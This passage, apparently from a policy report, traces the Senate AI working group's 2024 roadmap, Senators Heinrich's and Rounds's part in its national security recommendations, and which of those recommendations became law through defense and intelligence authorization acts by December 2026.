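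The $32 billion spending target came from the NSCAI's public report. According to the roadmap's summary of the second forum, on innovation, every participant supported spending at least as much as the commission had recommended. The participants included Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director. Heinrich and Rounds also had links to the commission. Heinrich had helped turn some of its early proposals into law, and José-Marie Griffiths, a former commissioner who took part in the workforce forum, runs a university in Rounds's state.

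The roadmap's summary of the national security forum shows Schumer's influence in its wording. In his opening remarks there, Schumer said that the group would discuss uses of AI ranging from "gaining intelligence insights" to "supercharging our cyber capabilities" and making drones and fighter jets more efficient. The summary has the same examples in the same order and in almost the same words, but credits them to the participants. Someone probably reused his remarks when writing it. This doesn't prove that Schumer's staff wrote the summary, since all four offices organized the forums and could have shared drafts.

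Some items fit Heinrich's and Rounds's interests, mostly those outside the Intelligence Committee. Rounds was the top Republican on the Armed Services subcommittee for cybersecurity, and the roadmap encourages legislation to increase the use of AI in American cyber capabilities. Heinrich had helped the Pentagon get special authority to hire AI specialists, and the roadmap has several items on military talent. The Restricted Data idea would be a natural one for Heinrich, whose state is home to Los Alamos National Laboratory. His most definite contribution is a civilian bill, the CREATE AI Act, which the senators endorsed by name. It would set up a national resource to give researchers and students better access to computing power, data and tools.

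The two remaining items, on leaks of classified information and monitoring adversaries' AI, are the most likely to have come from the Intelligence Committee, because they concern the agencies' own work. Neither is in the roadmap's summary of the national security forum. But the monitoring item could also have come from the July 2023 briefing, where intelligence and defense officials told dozens of senators about adversaries' AI, or from the forum, where Jack Shanahan asked for up-to-date comparisons with China and Russia. The item on leaks is harder to trace. Heinrich or Rounds may have suggested it, but so may the Director of National Intelligence, who could speak to Schumer directly.

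When they presented the roadmap, the two senators talked about security without mentioning intelligence. Rounds told Jalonick that the money would help the country compete, that it might help cure some cancers, and that better weapons systems could help avoid a war. Heinrich said that the American lead in AI would shape relations with allies and "competing powers" for a long time. *Heinrich, Schumer, Rounds, Young to Host Press Conference*, from Heinrich's office, described his record on AI at length, covering the AI Caucus, his defense legislation and the NSCAI, but not his seat on the Intelligence Committee. These omissions are weak evidence, because a member can't advertise classified work.

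Better evidence may exist in private, since the July briefing was classified, the forums were closed, and the senators have published no drafts or notes showing who proposed what. Heinrich's office mentioned "hundreds of stakeholder meetings", so even full transcripts of the forums would leave out much of what the senators heard. The senators told Jalonick that they had sometimes disagreed about the best way forward, but she did not report which points they disagreed on. Heinrich and Rounds plausibly carried some of the intelligence agencies' concerns into the roadmap, but the public record does not establish this for any single recommendation.

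### No limits on American surveillance

The national security chapter does not limit how American agencies use AI to watch people. The word "surveillance" appears only in a paragraph about digital trade that criticizes Russia and China. The closest the chapter comes to restricting an American security agency is the suggestion about autonomous weapons.

The senators had heard the case for limits from Toomey at the national security forum. Patel (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, proposed giving the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programs, a wider mandate to examine AI. The board had already informed the public about some of the government's most secret programs. Patel also wanted agencies such as the FBI to give people better ways to challenge decisions that AI had influenced. The roadmap's summary of the forum leaves out all these ideas and describes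 agreement on staying ahead of adversaries.

The senators partly met one of Patel's requests, for a comprehensive privacy law that would cover the government's purchase and use of personal data from private sources. They supported a comprehensive privacy law, but the topics they listed for it, such as consumer rights and data brokers, do not include what intelligence agencies may buy. Elsewhere they wrote that AI uses should not infringe on constitutional rights, but they did not propose a rule for the agencies.

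The roadmap adopts the NSCAI's spending target and cites it on bioweapons, but omits the privacy assessments that Toomey had reminded the working group of. It also omits the NSCAI's call for security agencies to publish fuller accounts of the personal information their systems use. These omissions are surprising because Heinrich had tried to restrict NSA surveillance a decade earlier. He may have argued for limits and lost, or left the subject to the Intelligence Committee.

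### The reception

Many companies were pleased with the roadmap. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, praised it, and an executive at GDIT, a government technology contractor, told MeriTalk that it "gets it right". Civil society groups mostly disliked it. They thought industry had too much influence, that the senators had put innovation ahead of safeguards, and that the roadmap had too few details. The senators usually answered that committees would write the laws. They repeated this in press releases, at a press conference and in calls with interested groups, according to Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm.

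Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told Miller and Hendrix that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" and had diverted the momentum for regulation into an industry-dominated process. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had attended the innovation forum, saw "deep giveaways for defense projects". Schumer replied, in Michigan Public's *A bipartisan group of senators unveils a plan to tackle artificial intelligence* (2024), that the experts had come "from all walks of life", including labor, civil rights groups and critics of AI. He told reporters that the group had never meant to replace the committees and that "it's going to be done by the committees" (FedScoop, *Government AI funding among priorities in Senate working group roadmap*).

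Committees can hold public hearings and call other witnesses, so this was a fair answer to the complaint about closed doors. It was less convincing as an answer to the complaint about influence, because the roadmap suggested what the committees should work on. The senators backed the increased investment that defense companies wanted, but did not adopt Brandon Tseng's request for regulatory waivers for national security AI.

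Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union made the most direct criticism of the security chapter. He said the senators supported more money for defense and intelligence uses of AI but offered "virtually nothing that would mandate the adoption of robust safeguards" for systems used in surveillance, watchlists, border searches and lethal force. Schumer had said earlier that month that innovation at the cost of "civil rights or liberties" would limit AI's potential, according to *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024). The senators could leave safeguards for the intelligence agencies to the Intelligence Committee, but they gave the committee no recommendations on them.

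Critics most often complained that the roadmap lacked details. Janet Haven of the research institute Data & Society, who had attended the forum on AI risks, called it a "warmed-over white paper" of things for Congress to consider or explore. The security chapter is a good example, because the senators cited no pending bills there, though they cited six by number elsewhere, and in several items they asked committees only to decide whether a policy is needed. According to Frazier, Schumer told critics that he had meant the roadmap to inform committees and had never intended it to produce legislation itself. He expected the committees to come back with bipartisan bills "that we can pass ... before the end of the year".

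## What became of the recommendations, May 2024 to December 2026

Most of the AI security measures Congress passed in the two years after the roadmap were sections of the defense authorization acts for fiscal years 2025 and 2026, each of which also included that year's intelligence authorization act. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most of the successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 had happened in the annual defense bill. The roadmap's recommendation on AGI also went through the defense bills.

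### From AGI to the AI Futures Steering Committee

The four senators had asked for a definition of AGI, a risk assessment, a policy and continued monitoring of adversaries, but they did not assign this work to a particular committee or set any dates.

On July 31, 2025, Rounds introduced a bill, U.S. Congress' *Senate Bill 2604* (2025), that would require the secretary of defense to set up an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would lead it, and the other members would be senior officers and Pentagon officials. The committee would study which technologies might lead to AGI, how close adversaries were to it, what the military could do with it, and how to defend against an enemy that had it. It would also write a strategy for adopting AGI, including new ways to pay for it, such as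 purchase commitments and loan guarantees. Its report to the congressional defense committees would be due on January 31, 2027.

Rounds also supplied the definition of AGI that the roadmap had asked for. His bill defined AGI as systems with "the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks.

S. 2604 did not pass on its own. In December 2025, House and Senate negotiators included a similar committee in their compromise defense bill, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence*. The provision became law on December 18 as section 1535, which calls the committee the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) has the same members, chairs and deadlines as S. 2604. The definition of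 AGI that Kraus quotes from an earlier version of the defense bill also matches the wording in S. 2604. The texts are clearly related, but the match does not show which came first.

In revising the committee's job, lawmakers dropped the definition of AGI and told the committee to write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve AGI. This avoids the argument over what counts as AGI, but the systems covered could change whenever a company releases a better model. Lawmakers also changed Rounds's strategy for adopting AGI to one for "risk-informed adoption, governance, and oversight" of advanced AI. The strategy must include guardrails that keep people involved in decisions, and the committee must assess whether commanders could override the AI. Lawmakers dropped the financing ideas and required the committee to meet at least every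 three months.

Section 1535 covers much of what the roadmap recommended on AGI, but from the military's point of view. The committee must forecast the path toward AGI over several time horizons, which is close to estimating its likelihood. It must also analyze dangers from adversaries' use of AI and from the Pentagon's own use, so a disaster caused by an American company's system, with no adversary involved, would not be covered.

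The intelligence agencies have only a small part. The undersecretary of defense for intelligence and security is a member, and the secretary of defense could add the NSA, which belongs to the Defense Department. Congress gave no seat to the Director of National Intelligence or the CIA, and the report goes to the defense committees. Rounds's bill taking up the AGI recommendation went to the Armed Services Committee, where he also sits, so it is poor evidence that he was acting for the Intelligence Committee.

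In a March 2026 letter, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, suggested questions for the committee to study (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). He wanted to know how precisely the United States could estimate the gap between Chinese and American AI, and whether it could detect advanced systems that China was building in secret data centers. He thought the committee could tell the intelligence agencies which questions mattered most, and he asked for a staff briefing within 60 days.

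It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the April deadline. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, reported that as of June 30, 2026, no public materials indicated whether the committee existed or had met. They did not consider this necessarily a bad sign, since the law does not require the Pentagon to announce either. But they noted that Congress had provided no dedicated staff or budget, and that the committee might meet only three or four times before its report was due. Its members are some of the busiest people in the Pentagon and could easily delegate the work to subordinates with less authority.

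The department's leaders may also be less interested in the cautious parts of the job. In a January 2026 strategy that Kraus quotes, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the committee's report, so outsiders should be able to judge some of the work. The committee expires on December 31, 2027.

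### The Intelligence Committee's 2024 bill

On May 22, 2024, a week after the roadmap's release, the Senate Intelligence Committee approved the fiscal 2025 intelligence authorization bill by 17 votes to 0. The bill's AI sections were probably not a response to the roadmap, since a week is very little time to draft a bill of that size. *Senate Intelligence Committee Passes FY25 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2024), from Senator Mark Warner's office, highlighted two of these sections, one on threats involving AI and one on a security center at the NSA.

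The first, U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act FY 2025, Title V, Section 504* (2024), would have given the president 180 days to create procedures for AI companies, their commercial customers and independent researchers to voluntarily warn the government about threats. These included the use of AI to write malicious software or design a pathogen, foreign influence campaigns, and attacks on AI systems themselves. In return, agencies could have briefed companies on foreign attempts to exploit their products.

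The final law, U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), omits Section 504, and its table of contents lists nothing corresponding to it. Two other AI proposals are also missing: a voluntary database of AI safety incidents, and penalties for removing the digital marks that identify AI-generated media.

The AI Security Center survived in reduced form as section 6504. The NSA already had such a center, but the law gave it a legal basis and two main jobs. It develops guidance on defending against attempts to manipulate AI systems or extract information from them, and it promotes secure use of AI in national security systems and the defense industry. The committee had also wanted the center to offer a test-bed where outside researchers could study the security of AI systems, but Congress left that out. The NSA's director can close the center after three years,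 but must first explain why to the intelligence committees.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on the bill, *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), is the best public evidence of what Heinrich and Rounds did in committee, because it names the sponsors of the amendments. Neither senator sponsored an amendment on AI. The committee started from Warner and Rubio's joint bill. John Cornyn of Texas sponsored changes to its provisions on emerging technologies, and Warner sponsored the penalties for removing digital marks. Heinrich or Rounds could have suggested something before the meeting, but there is no public record of it.

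Heinrich's own amendment would have limited which kinds of communications company the government could order to help it collect foreigners' messages under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. He also voted to raise staff pay at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which Patel had wanted to strengthen, to match that of intelligence employees. Rounds voted against the raise, which passed 9–8. Neither measure is in the final intelligence act. Heinrich was still trying to restrain the agencies a week after he published a roadmap with no limits on their surveillance. This makes it more plausible that he had left the subject to the Intelligence Committee, although neither measure was specifically about AI.

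### Theft of AI, and the fiscal 2027 bill

Congress gave the AI Security Center more to do in the fiscal 2026 defense authorization law. Section 6601 requires the NSA to identify weaknesses in cybersecurity and the AI supply chain in order to develop guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by hostile governments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), other sections require testing standards for common uses of AI in the intelligence community and the removal of the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from the community's systems. Kraus and the Congressional Research Service explain section 6601 without crediting any senator.

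Section 6601 addresses a different problem from the roadmap's recommendation on leaks. The NSA's guidance is meant to stop a foreign government from stealing an AI model, while the roadmap's recommendation dealt with the risk that a model might reveal classified information to an ordinary user or work it out from public facts. A model perfectly protected against theft could still do either.

In May 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee returned to the ideas that Congress had dropped in 2024. Its fiscal 2027 bill has eleven sections on AI, which the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes. Section 701 would start a three-year pilot program for the AI Security Center to share threat intelligence with the developers of the most advanced models. Section 704 would restore the test-bed and let outside researchers use it to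 test models before release. The committee also argued that faster security clearances for leading AI companies and researchers would help the country counter foreign threats.

Section 709 comes closest to the roadmap's request for a policy on exporting powerful models. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to send the president and the intelligence committees a risk assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of advanced AI technology. The committee wanted the requirement to cover advanced chips, the equipment for making them, and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The section would not create a new export control or affect models that developers can publish without a license.

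Several other sections would put conditions on how the agencies themselves use AI. The Director of National Intelligence would have to review the use of AI in choosing targets for lethal strikes, require labels on AI output used for targeting, and tell the intelligence committees about novel uses before they begin. The roadmap had nothing similar. *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*, from Senator Mark Kelly's office, credits the Arizona Democrat with leading measures of this kind. Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in the committee's report that he had championed the measures against the spread of AI to adversaries. The report does not name the sponsors of the 22 amendments the committee adopted together, so Heinrich or Rounds may have written some of them.

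The committee approved the bill 14–3, with Rounds and Young in favor and Heinrich against. In a joint statement with Ron Wyden, Heinrich objected that the committee had prevented debate on "certain classified activities" and said he was concerned about the activities themselves. He did not mention AI. Rounds joined four other Republicans in a statement praising the bill for keeping the agencies out of purely domestic matters, partly by banning the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting information about Americans.

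The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July, with what its chairman called a "particularly strong focus on the global AI race" (House Intelligence Committee (2026)). By mid-October, the full House had passed the fiscal 2027 defense bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved it (Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*). Basumallik and colleagues wrote that the drafts included provisions on autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI.

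### Heinrich's defense measures

Heinrich's recorded contributions are in defense law, although he does not sit on Armed Services. *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, from Heinrich's office, credits him with a provision of the fiscal 2020 defense act that required the Pentagon to plan for a strong digital engineering workforce. The fiscal 2025 act required the department to carry out that plan urgently and focus on AI staff.

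The roadmap's recommendation on careers for digital engineers, one of the few to mention the intelligence community, cited Section 230 of the same fiscal 2020 act as its outline. Section 230 is very probably Heinrich's provision. If so, this is the recommendation about the intelligence agencies that can best be traced to one of the two senators, although the provision began as a Pentagon workforce measure and the roadmap extended it to the agencies. Congress separately made AI a priority field for staff exchanges between the agencies and private companies, and allowed these exchanges to last five years instead of three.

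Heinrich's office also links him to the law on autonomous weapons. In 2024 he proposed an amendment to make the Pentagon report its approvals of lethal autonomous weapons, and the fiscal 2025 act includes a similar requirement. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the reports are due annually through 2029. The Pentagon can still change its policy on these weapons, but the fiscal 2026 act requires it to tell the defense committees within 30 days when it waives the policy, and to explain why.

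### Which security recommendations became law

The table covers the main security recommendations and the public parts of the fiscal 2025 and 2026 laws.

| Roadmap recommendation | Result by December 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Define AGI, assess its risks and set a policy | Pentagon committee must study AGI and propose a policy; no definition | Partly enacted |
| Sustain monitoring of adversaries' AI | Same committee must assess adversaries; no new long-term duty for the intelligence agencies | Partly enacted |
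| Develop AI careers in defense and intelligence | Renewed Pentagon workforce requirement; longer exchanges between the agencies and companies | Partly enacted |
| Require notice of autonomous weapons, or write the policy into law | Reports on approvals and notice of waivers | Enacted as reporting |
| Reduce biological threats that AI makes worse | Intelligence strategy on biotechnology threats, not specific to AI | Partly enacted |
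| Stop models from leaking or reconstructing secrets | No direct counterpart; section 6601 covers theft | Left |
| Decide when to put export controls on powerful models | Risk assessments proposed in the fiscal 2027 bill | Left |
| Develop a test for classifying dangerous AI systems | No counterpart | Left |

Congress most readily adopted recommendations that asked agencies to study or report on something. Those it did not adopt would have been harder on companies, especially the classification test, which could have taken a finished product off the market. The administration was also acting against the recommendations on exports, and Kraus noted its efforts to approve sales of high-performance AI chips to China.

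The entry on monitoring may understate what happened. Each year's intelligence authorization includes a classified spending schedule that has the force of law, so Congress could be paying for more surveillance of foreign AI programs without any public sign.

### The civilian bills

The CREATE AI Act, the bill on shared research resources that the roadmap endorsed by name, has not become law. The Commerce Committee approved the first version, S. 2714, in the last Congress. Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, reintroduced it in 2026 as S. 4441. Don Beyer and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a companion bill in the House.

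In May 2025, Heinrich asked the public for ideas on the American Science Acceleration Project, a bipartisan plan to build national AI infrastructure and make scientific advances ten times faster by 2030.

### The position in December 2026

When they reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, the senators gave different reasons for supporting it. Heinrich wanted wider access to AI, but also "the right safeguards" to ensure people used it safely, ethically and in the public interest. Rounds said the bill would help achieve the goals of President Trump's AI Action Plan and expand the work of universities in South Dakota. Young said the country could not cede leadership in AI to China.

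Heinrich, Rounds and Young are now all voting members of the Intelligence Committee. Young joined in 2025 and was a member when it approved the fiscal 2026 intelligence authorization bill that July, according to GIANT FM's *Young Applauds Committee Passage of Intelligence Authorization Act*. The three split in May 2026, when Heinrich supported a proposal by Wyden to stop intelligence contractors from collecting and selling certain location data, and Rounds and Young opposed it. The proposal failed 8–9 along party lines.

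That one-vote Republican majority will end in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress after winning them in November 2026, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Bills not enacted by then will lapse, so the CREATE AI Act would need to be reintroduced, as would the intelligence bill's AI sections if Congress does not finish them first. The Pentagon's report on AGI is due on January 31 and will go to defense committees under Democratic control.
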